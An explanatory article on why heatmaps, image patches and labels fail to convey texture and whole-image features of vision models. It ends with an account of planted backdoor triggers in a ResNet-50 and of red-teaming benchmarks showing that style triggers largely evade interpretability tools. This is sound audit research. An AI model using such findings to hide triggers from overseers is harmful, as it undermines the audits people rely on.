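# Model features that human-facing explanation formats cannot express

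## What does it mean for an explanation format to be unable to express a feature?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, without recording what those numbers represent. Researchers therefore examine the network's internals and present their findings, usually in one of four formats: an image patch, a heatmap, a set of example inputs or a short text label.

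These formats work well for features that respond to a floppy ear or the name of a country, but badly for some that respond to other things, such as the overall contrast of a photograph, a pixel pattern too faint to see, or the tone of a whole letter. A feature is *expressible* in a format if a person can use the explanation to predict where or when the feature will fire (become strongly active) on new inputs.

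### Activations, features and directions

A neural network works in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one position in the input. A position is a token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model and a small region of the image in a vision model. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures one layer of an image network as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third lists the channels, which are the detectors that the network applies at every position. An activation is one column of the cube, and each number in the column belongs to one neuron.

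A *feature* is a property of the input that a model represents internally and that can affect its output. The field has not settled on one definition, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects that go by the name. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that raising or suppressing a feature should change what the model does. They also reserve the word for representations of human-interpretable concepts, although they grant that a network may use concepts with no natural human description. The first definition above leaves the present question open, but this restriction would settle it by definition, since a representation that nobody can interpret would not count as a feature.

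Most current methods look for features as *directions*. An activation with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the feature is present. For example, if an activation has two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) scores 5 and the activation (4, −3) scores 0, which means the feature is absent. Someone who looked only at the first number would wrongly conclude that the feature is stronger in the second activation, because 4 is larger than 3.

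The idea that networks store features as directions is a hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces its popular form to work from 2022. Barez and colleagues report that some features look more like curved surfaces than straight lines. Still, directions represent features better than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show a neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared a random sample of learned features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

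The features in that study came from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers run a large amount of text or images through the model, collect the activations at one layer, and train the SAE to take in an activation and give the same activation back. This would be trivial without a restriction on the middle step. An encoder first turns the activation h into a list z that is usually several times longer, and a penalty pushes nearly all the entries of z to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions that belong to the remaining entries, each multiplied by its entry, to produce a rebuilt activation ĥ. In the standard form, training minimises the average of

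‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of z, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Each learned direction then counts as one feature. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, nothing in this procedure rewards a direction for making sense to a person. The meaning has to come afterwards, when a person or another model looks at the inputs where a direction is most active and gives it a name.

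### What each format can hold

A patch is a piece of an image, usually the piece where the feature is most active. It can show colours, edges, a bit of surface or part of an object, but not a relation between two far corners of the image or an average over the whole of it. The viewer also has to guess which of the patch's contents matter. A crop might contain a dog's ear, some brown fur, a curved outline and a blurred lawn, and the feature might depend on any of these.

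A *heatmap* assigns each pixel or token a share of the responsibility for an output or for a feature's activity. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, describe such methods as answering the "where" but leaving the "what" open. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels contains 100,352 numbers, while a heatmap over the positions has only 196. Two different detectors that fire in the same place therefore produce the same heatmap. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also doubt that it makes sense to assign responsibility to individual pixels, since a pixel's meaning depends so heavily on the pixels around it.

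*Top examples* are the inputs on which a feature is most active. They are the richest of the four formats because they show whole inputs, which must contain whatever the feature responds to. They come without a description of what the inputs have in common. Nine photographs of dogs on lawns share dogs, lawns, fur, daylight and perhaps a make of camera, and the viewer has to work out which of these activates the feature and which merely tend to accompany the cause. Top examples also omit inputs that activate the feature only weakly.

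*Feature visualisation* tries to avoid the problem by generating an image instead of finding one. The procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the feature's activity. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes this as the reverse of training, since the network's weights stay fixed and the input changes. Without further constraints, the image fills with fine noise that activates the feature strongly but means nothing to a viewer. Researchers therefore penalise fine detail, or shift and rotate the image between steps so that only robust patterns survive. They may also use a second model that has learned what natural images look like. This produces the most realistic images, but makes it unclear which model a given detail came from.

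Fel and colleagues use a different method, which treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (how much of it the image contains) and a phase (where its crests fall). The method fixes the magnitudes at the average for natural photographs and adjusts only the phases, because experiments on human vision show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. This makes the pictures much clearer, but leaves little room to show a feature that responds to how much fine detail an image contains, because the method fixes that amount beforehand.

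A label can express only what fits in a few words. Unlike the other formats, it can state a generalisation outright, such as "legal text in French", which readers would have to infer from examples. But it blurs distinctions even among familiar things. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues found several detectors in GoogLeNet that all fit the label "floppy ear" but seem to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it.

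Researchers often combine formats. For example, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) gave people a synthetic picture, nine top images and a heatmap for each image, then tested what they had understood. Combining formats helps when one shows what another leaves out, as when a heatmap marks the relevant part of a photograph, but it helps much less when none of them can express the property.

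### Why a feature does not get through

An explanation can fail to convey a feature to a person because its format cannot represent the feature, because the person cannot perceive it, or because the person perceives it but has no word for it. Distinguishing these cases is useful because they have different remedies.

The heatmap format is the only obstacle to explaining overall contrast, since people easily see contrast and have a word for it. Every part of the image contributes to contrast, so a correct heatmap would be shaded more or less evenly and would look as if the method had failed. Two copies of the same photograph, one with the contrast turned down, would show the feature clearly.

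Unconstrained feature visualisation produces noisy images that activate a feature very strongly but look like static to people, so the obstacle is human perception. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect a similar problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that cause a model to make mistakes. They expect such inputs to continue to exist and people to be unable to reason about them. More images of the same kind would not help. Someone would first have to convert the signal into a form that people can see, for instance by amplifying it.

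A milder problem is that the language may lack a word for the feature. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues give the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. Most people would recognise it at once, but English has no ordinary noun for it. A short label would lose such a feature, but a few photographs would convey it well.

A sorting task can help to tell the cases apart. People see one pile of whole inputs on which the feature fires and another on which it does not, then sort new inputs into the piles. If they sort well and describe the difference in the same way, the earlier format was the obstacle. If they sort well but cannot put the difference into words, the obstacle is vocabulary. If they cannot sort the inputs, they may be unable to perceive the property, or the inputs may have too many other visible properties for them to pick it out.

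Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise the possibility of alien concepts, which matter to a model's computation but which no translation or teaching could make comprehensible to people. They conjecture that networks contain few or no important alien concepts, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this. The existing evidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, because most interpretability research, as Barez and colleagues observe, has concentrated on concepts that people readily understand.

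### Faithful and expressible

An explanation is *faithful* when it is true of the model, whether or not anyone understands it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it matches both the model's final output and what the model computes at each layer.

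By that standard, a complete record of every multiplication and addition in the network would be a perfect explanation. Such a record would be accurate but useless to a human reader. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers can already run the network and inspect every step, yet nobody considers this sufficient for understanding.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give an example of the opposite. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, feature visualisation produced a picture with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which seemed to show that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that pushed the pictures to differ from one another. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon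 whose colour and texture happened to resemble a dog's coat. The first picture did activate the neuron, so it was accurate in a narrow sense, but a viewer would draw a clear and false conclusion from it.

Errors of this sort are more dangerous because a clear explanation gives people no reason to look for a better one. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same warning about language models, whose fluent explanations can hide a reliance on spurious correlations.

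### Two tests

Prediction is the more direct test. The experimenter gives a person the explanation, shows them an input they have not seen, and asks whether the feature fires on it, or where. Colin and colleagues did this by having participants click on new images. The choice of new inputs matters a lot, because someone who believed the feature detected dog heads would do well on photographs of dogs and be wrong only about the spoon.

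To test many features, researchers often use a language model instead of a person. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predicted their activity on held-out text. The features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons by this measure. Such scores are weaker evidence about people, because a language model may pick up on cues in an explanation that a human reader would miss. Šekrst and Geld, drawing on OpenAI's early work on automatic labelling, describe another problem that also affects human predictors. A label may name something that only accompanies the real cause, and so predict very well on familiar data but fail when the data change.

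The other test is reconstruction: can someone, or some program, rebuild the activation from the explanation alone? The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one, h̄ the average activation over the whole data set, and E stands for the mean over many inputs. A method that ignores the explanation and always returns the average scores 0, and exact recovery scores 1. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use this score for a pair of language models, one of which turns activations into text while the other turns the text back into activations. Reconstruction covers everything in an activation at once, where a prediction test usually covers one feature at a time, and it needs no human judges.

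A high FVE (fraction of variance explained) does not show that an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while describing it wrongly, just as a nickname can identify a person without being accurate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one version of the method, which tended to quote long stretches of the input, reached an FVE of about 0.8. A program that received only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description of the activation, reached 0.64, so copying those tokens was enough to get most of the score.

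Both tests depend on how long the explanation may be. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) measured this for an image classifier, using explanations that join named concepts with logical operators. The score was the area where the neuron fired and the explanation also held, divided by the area where at least one of these was true. The mean score was 0.059 with a single concept and 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron looked like a bullring detector under a one-concept label, but a longer label showed that it responded to fields in general. Gains were small beyond ten concepts, and even at ten, about nine-tenths of the combined area was covered by only the neuron or only the explanation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) suggests that some of the remaining behaviour would probably need even longer formulas, which would be harder to read.

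*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) builds this trade-off into the comparison of SAEs by counting the bits in an explanation and preferring the shorter one. Shortness is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark. But without some limit on length the tests are uninformative, because a writer could spell out an activation number by number in English and score an FVE of 1. Hewitt and colleagues also allow that any concept may have a description if the description can be long and cumbersome enough. Whether a feature is expressible therefore depends on the space available as well as on the format, and a feature that cannot be expressed in a five-word label may be expressible in a page.

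## Why do heatmaps and image patches miss textures and whole-image statistics?

A texture is a pattern whose statistics are much the same wherever you sample it, such as fur, gravel or woven cloth. A whole-image statistic is a number computed from all the pixels together, such as average brightness, contrast or sharpness. Heatmaps and patches both present a feature by marking a location in the image, but textures and whole-image statistics don't have a single location to mark.

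Image models do learn such features. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), Fel, Béthune and colleagues extracted 10,000 features from a late layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and grouped similar ones together. Some groups responded to structured parts such as ears and insect legs. Others responded to the colour of sky or grass, the soft blur of an out-of-focus background, or low-resolution images. The features that took the least computation, including colour and blur, tended to have more influence on the model's decisions. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues used counterfactual images (altered versions of real ones) and found a link between the classification of chest X-rays and their exposure, which is a property of the whole picture. Underexposed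 X-rays were more likely to be classified as abnormal.

### How attribution divides an output among pixels

Attribution methods compute the pixel shares that a heatmap displays. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, is simple enough to work through by hand. The user first picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing here", often a black image. The method then moves from the baseline to the real image x in small steps, changing all the pixels together. At each step it computes how fast the output F would change if pixel i alone changed slightly, which is the gradient for that pixel. The pixel's share is its average gradient along the path, multiplied by the total change in the pixel:

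IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The method uses gradients along the whole path because an output can level off, so the gradient at the real image alone is not enough. Sundararajan and his co-authors give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input caused the rise. Using the whole path also guarantees that the shares add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

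A heatmap can satisfy completeness and still leave out a great deal about the output. For example, the brightness of 100 grey pixels in a ring might alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, with a baseline of 0.5 everywhere. Feature A, a crude texture detector, is the mean absolute difference between neighbouring pixels. Feature B, a crude measure of contrast, is 20 times the mean squared distance from 0.5. Every pair of neighbours differs by 0.2, so A equals 0.2. Every pixel is 0.1 away from 0.5, so B equals 20 × 0.01, which is also 0.2. Both features are zero at the baseline.

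Each pixel's share is its average gradient along the path multiplied by its change in brightness. Brightening one of the 0.6 pixels widens its gap with both neighbours, so its gradient for A is 2/100, or 0.02, all along the path. Multiplied by the pixel's change of 0.1, this gives 0.002. For B the gradient grows steadily from 0 to 0.04, averaging 0.02, so the share is again 0.002. For a 0.4 pixel the gradient and the change are both negative, so the product is the same. Both heatmaps therefore show 0.002 on every pixel.

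If all the 0.6 pixels are then moved to one half of the ring and all the 0.4 pixels to the other, B stays at 0.2, because each pixel is as far from 0.5 as before. A falls to 0.004, because only two of the 100 neighbouring pairs still differ. Both heatmaps are correct, but nobody could have predicted this result from them, so heatmaps cannot express either feature.

A heatmap of the rearranged ring would separate the two features. A's credit would fall on the four pixels at the borders between the halves, 0.001 each, while B's heatmap would stay flat. But a viewer would already need a good guess about the feature to know which rearrangement to try.

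Changing the baseline also makes the heatmaps differ but does not make them much more informative. With a black baseline, A's heatmap has 0.012 at each bright pixel and −0.008 at each dark one, and B's has −0.048 at every pixel. A's value would not change if the bright and dark pixels swapped places, but a viewer would probably take A for a detector of bright pixels.

How a method splits credit between pixels that act together is also partly a matter of convention. Sundararajan and his co-authors consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a rival method from the economics of cost sharing gives each input half. The researchers concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations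 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients is unique. They supply four other sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. Such axioms constrain how a method divides credit, and a method can satisfy them all while giving A and B the same heatmap.

Heatmaps are still useful when location is enough to reveal what the model is using. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which 1,150 people studied a model's predictions, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its answers on new images without heatmaps. One model told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. After three training sessions, people who had seen integrated-gradients heatmaps predicted this model's answers correctly 73% of the time, compared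 with 63% for people who had seen none. The figures were 85% and 79% on a task of classifying leaves, and 58% and 59% on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The model had misclassified half of the ImageNet photographs used, and none of the six heatmap methods raised the overall score on them.

How hard it was to tell *what* in the marked region drove the decision appeared to predict these failures better than standard faithfulness measures did. However, the experiment did not isolate textures, and the model's mistakes on ImageNet may have been harder to anticipate for other reasons.

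### What fits in a patch

A 64-by-64-pixel patch covers about 8% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Suppose a feature measures average sharpness, from 0 for a photograph that is blurred all over to 1 for one that is sharp all over. A sharp patch could come from a photograph where the feature is 1, or from one that is blurred everywhere else, where the feature is only about 0.08. Someone who sees only the patch cannot tell which, and enlarging the crop helps only as it approaches the whole image.

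Textures are easier to show in a patch, since any reasonably large piece of gravel looks like gravel, but the size of the patch still matters. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, point out that one bottle is an object but many bottles side by side look like a texture. If a feature responds to that texture, a crop that happens to fit a single bottle would wrongly suggest that the feature detects bottles.

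### "This looks like that"

Some researchers have built patches into the model itself, so that the explanation is part of the computation rather than reconstructed afterwards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented the original design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* and trained it to recognise 200 bird species. An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of activations, each of which is a list of numbers. The model also stores ten prototypes per species, which are lists of the same length. Training replaces each prototype with the nearest activation from a training image of the same species, so every prototype has a real image patch to represent it.

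To classify a new bird, the model measures the distance d between each prototype p and the activation z at each of the 49 positions, and converts it into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where d = ‖z − p‖

The small number ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. For each prototype the model keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, and each species' score is a weighted sum of these highest scores. The user sees part of the new photograph beside a training patch. In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow matches the head of another clay-coloured sparrow with a score of 3.95, while the best match for a Brewer's sparrow prototype scores 1.45.

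This offers more than a heatmap, because the viewer can compare the two patches. But s depends on a single distance between two lists of at least 128 numbers, and a small distance does not show which visual properties the patches share. The format also cannot express an average over the image, because each prototype counts only at the position where it matches best.

In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) illustrate the ambiguity with a prototype of a white pelican. The match could depend on the white neck or on the beak's orange color or shape. To find out, they altered one property of the photograph at a time and recorded how far the similarity score dropped. The five alterations were shifting the hues, reducing the saturation, reducing the contrast, warping the shapes with a wave-like distortion,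 and smoothing away fine texture. They tuned these so that each moved the network's activations by the same average distance, which makes the drops comparable.

Across 2,000 prototypes, the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely, while saturation and contrast had a moderate influence. Some of the patches were misleading. One showed webbed feet, but hue mattered a lot and shape hardly mattered. Its best matches among other species were birds with red feet. Another showed a red eye, but the redness was fairly unimportant, and the birds it matched had dark and light stripes around the eye.

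These scores can rank only the properties that the researchers thought to alter, and the alterations overlap, since smoothing a texture also softens outlines a little. Nauta and colleagues had no independent record of what each prototype detected. Researchers can have such a record only when they plant the texture or style in the model themselves. The results are also rather coarse. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) object in *LucidPPN* that a user who learns that colour is important still doesn't know which colour.

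A property missing from the list can dominate the match. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) applied heavy JPEG compression to the same bird photographs, but only for half of the species. Compression leaves faint blocky traces over the whole image, which people barely notice. Three ProtoPNets trained on these photographs reached 80% to 82% accuracy on test images compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% on the uncompressed originals. The networks had evidently learned to use the traces, but their explanations displayed matching heads and wings, with no sign of the compression. Adding random compression to all the training images brought accuracy on the originals back to about 76%, so the fault could be fixed once someone knew of it.

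Later designs reduce the ambiguity. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training patches for each prototype. If the patches share a shade of blue and little else, the viewer can infer that the match was based on colour. Pach and colleagues split the network into two branches. One processes the photograph in greyscale, and the other processes a tiny colour version one pixel at a time, so it cannot use shape. The model multiplies the two scores, so a user can see that a bird's head matched in form but not in colour. People using these explanations identified the correct answer more accurately than people using those of an earlier prototype network. However, the greyscale branch still combines shape and texture. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on such models, still lists the unexplained match among the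 open problems.

User studies do not always test whether people can tell which property of a region the model responded to. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people looked at a prototype and picked which of four regions in a new image the model would match to it. They also judged whether prototypes showed a consistent part. Someone can choose the right region, such as a bird's belly, without knowing whether its colour or its plumage produced the match.

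### How much do image models rely on texture?

How much these failures matter depends on how much image models use texture. For some years the standard view was that they used little else, largely because of the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. The researchers used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to give one object the surface of a second, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 classified this picture as an Indian elephant. Across 1,280 such images, counting only answers that named either the shape or the texture, people classified by shape 96% of the time, ResNet-50 22%, and three other networks 17% to 43%. All four networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image model. After training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, ResNet-50 classified by shape 81% of the time, so its preference for texture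 was not a fixed consequence of its design.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the finding. The "texture" in the mixed pictures also included colour and pieces of outline, and it filled the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

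Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves edges, or removed the colour. Twenty people and twelve models classified the results. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained for people and for three of the models, including CLIP, which is trained to match images with text.

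| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Losing local shape hurts the basic ResNet-50 far more than losing texture, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older experiment had mostly detected a reliance on local shape. The title of their paper overstates their results. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so the test of texture was gentler. Even so, ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture, while people lost 2%. The result also depends on the type of image. Models trained on aerial and satellite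 images lost a lot of accuracy from the same smoothing, presumably because fields and housing estates differ mainly in surface pattern.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both experiments. The ratio of shape answers to texture answers doesn't show how well a model uses either, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Also, when they asked people to identify the textures in the older mixed pictures, the participants agreed only weakly (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). With cleaner pictures, made from categories that have a distinctive shape or a distinctive texture, CNNs recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average.

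The evidence that CNNs use texture has held up, but the older claim that they use it *instead of* shape has not. Every study in this dispute had to alter the images to test which one the networks used. Heatmaps could not have settled the question, because the texture of an elephant's ear and the local shape of its folds occupy the same pixels.

### Attribution by scale

An attribution method can divide a model's output among the waves that make up an image instead of among its pixels. These range from slow waves for broad areas of light and dark to fast ones for fine detail. Each wave extends over the whole image, so the attribution can't show where a feature is. Wavelets are a compromise, since each is a short ripple with a position, size and orientation. A wavelet's coefficient measures how much of that ripple the image contains.

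*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) computes gradients with respect to an image's wavelet coefficients. Since the image can be rebuilt exactly from these coefficients, the formula for integrated gradients still applies, with coefficients in place of pixels. The earlier *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023) masks groups of coefficients and tests how the model responds to the altered images. Both methods can show the importance of a texture. In one example from Kasmi and colleagues, a model recognises an elephant by its trunk and ears, and the map splits their importance into fine skin texture, medium-sized contours and coarse edges, which a pixel heatmap would merge into one bright area.

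In the ring of pixels, the alternating pattern consists of a single wave, the fastest one the ring can hold, so that wave receives the full 0.2 for feature A and also for feature B. The map now correctly shows that fine alternation produced the output, but it still does not separate the two features. When the bright pixels are gathered in one half, about four-fifths of B's credit moves to the slowest wave, although B has no preference for any scale. A single map therefore mixes what the feature responds to with what the image contains. The two features are easier to tell apart in photographs, which contain many scales at once. Most of A's credit would go to the fine scales, whereas B's would be divided among the waves according to their strength.

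What a scale means to a reader without training in signal processing depends on the kind of image. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies the masking method to detecting rooftop solar panels in aerial images, where a pixel covers a known distance on the ground. Details of one to two pixels correspond to objects 10 to 20 centimetres across. In one image, the model relied on a solar panel at three scales but on a swimming pool only at the scale of four to eight pixels, or roughly 40 to 80 centimetres. An inspector can reason about sizes like these, but in an ordinary photograph a detail four pixels wide could be a cat's whisker or a distant lamp post.

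The most readable version is probably a picture rebuilt from the important coefficients alone. In the elephant example, this picture keeps fine detail near the centre and loses it in the background. Most people could conclude that the model needed the fine detail of the animal's surface but not of its surroundings. They could not tell whether it needed wrinkles specifically or whether any rough surface would have worked. A feature that tracks overall contrast would still be hard to recognise, because contrast involves every scale. Kasmi and colleagues report that their maps match or beat other gradient-based methods on faithfulness, but faithfulness scores are calculated without human readers, and in the experiments with huskies, leaves and ImageNet photographs they did not predict which heatmaps helped people.

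## Do explanations help people find a texture or style planted in a model?

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer by training a model to respond wrongly to a property they choose, such as a fork or the look of elephant skin. Audits of language models also use such *planted triggers*. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted several triggers, including styles, and tested whether interpretability tools helped people identify them.

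### The twelve triggers

The researchers worked mainly with one ResNet-50 and planted 12 triggers in it, each tied to one wrong answer. Patch triggers are small pictures pasted into a photograph. Style triggers give the whole photograph the colours and textures of another picture. Object triggers are everyday things that happen to appear in the scene.

| Type | Trigger (and the wrong answer it causes) | Share of images on which it works |
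|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star on a wallet (orangutan), strawberry on a red wolf (goose) | 92–98% |
| Style | jaguar (vizsla, a breed of dog), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans on a piggy bank (ruler), wood grain on a ladle (capuchin monkey) | 82–100% |
| Object | fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (mobile phone), doughnut (spoonbill, a wading bird) | 31–43% |

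The model's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would give little hint that anything was wrong.

### Heatmaps against an edge detector

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on an easy task. Each tool received photographs that already contained a patch trigger, and its heatmap only had to highlight the patch. They scored each heatmap by its correlation with a mask that was 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the model.

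Most of the tools struggled to beat the edge detector on both the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19. Five did somewhat better on average. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes, beat it consistently.

This experiment left out the style triggers. Its score would not have worked for them because the mask for a style would be 1 at every pixel, and a correlation with a constant is undefined.

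### Synthesised pictures and a multiple-choice test

Heatmaps are of little use without an image that contains the trigger. Synthesis tools avoid this problem by constructing an image that pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues tested nine such tools, two of them new.

Four of the nine methods can only produce a patch. One adjusts the pixels of the patch directly, and two use an image generator, which makes the patch look more natural. The fourth, SNAFUE, searches a large collection of real image fragments for ones the model represents similarly to a synthetic patch.

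The other five can change the whole image. TABOR normally looks for a small, localised change, but the researchers loosened its limits for the style triggers. The remaining four are versions of feature visualisation. Two maximise the output neuron for the wrong answer, and two maximise inner neurons that contribute to it. Within each pair, one builds the image from waves and the other generates it with a small neural network.

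For each of the nine tools, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trigger and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together, for a total of 1,000 people. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For patches and styles the options were pictures, so nobody had to put a texture into words.

No tool led people to the right answer more than 49% of the time on average. TABOR and the two wave-based visualisations showed no convincing success on any type of trigger. The best single tools were SNAFUE, the two that used an image generator, and the network-drawn visualisation of the output neuron. People who saw the results of all the tools at once did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No tool was generally successful on styles.

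### The 2024 competition

The benchmark then became a public competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that styles had been the hardest triggers to discover, and the organisers invited methods suited to them. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries evaluated on the same multiple-choice test. One, an improved version of a generator-based patch tool, set a new record.

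Entrants could also try to identify four secret object triggers without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and they worked on only 18% to 40% of images. Two of the five teams that tried found all four, and two others found three.

For every patch and object trigger, at least one method succeeded in either the original benchmark or the competition. Styles "remain elusive", according to the competition report. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be bad at interpreting styles, that styles may be too hard for crowdworkers to recognise, or both.

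In one entry, Moore and Shriver synthesised a patch for each trigger and had software caption it. The software described the clownfish patch as a clown fish in the water and the sandwich patch as a hamburger with lettuce and tomato. But its captions for textures and styles failed to identify the trigger. It described the jaguar-style patch as a dog standing in the grass with a toy, the elephant skin patch as a plate of food with a banana, the wood grain patch as birds on a tree branch, and the jellybeans patch as a dog in a basket with a cake.

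### Why did people miss the styles?

The model had learned the styles well. They worked on 82% to 100% of images, while the object triggers, which people did find, worked on less than half.

The patch format is a more plausible cause, because a patch cannot show a property of the whole image. Three of the four best tools in the original benchmark produce only patches. A patch filled with jaguar spots would probably still have been enough for people to pick the jaguar out of eight pictures, but the tools may not find such a patch. They search for whichever patch pushes the model hardest towards the wrong answer. If the model responds only when the style covers most of the photograph, a small piece of it will have little effect, and the search will return a different patch.

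Tools without this restriction also failed. Most of the whole-image tools in the benchmark did badly on everything, so their failure on styles is weak evidence. The failure of the network-drawn visualisation of the output neuron is better evidence, because that tool was among the best overall and could fill the entire picture. Two competition entries were also free of the restriction. One generated whole images, while the other, *TextCAVs* (2024), produced no images and instead ranked words by how sensitive the model is to the corresponding concepts, compared with a model that has no planted triggers. It identified all four secret objects. Its failure on styles may partly reflect its vocabulary, since the candidate words came from asking a language model for words similar to each ImageNet class, and most of those classes are objects and animals.

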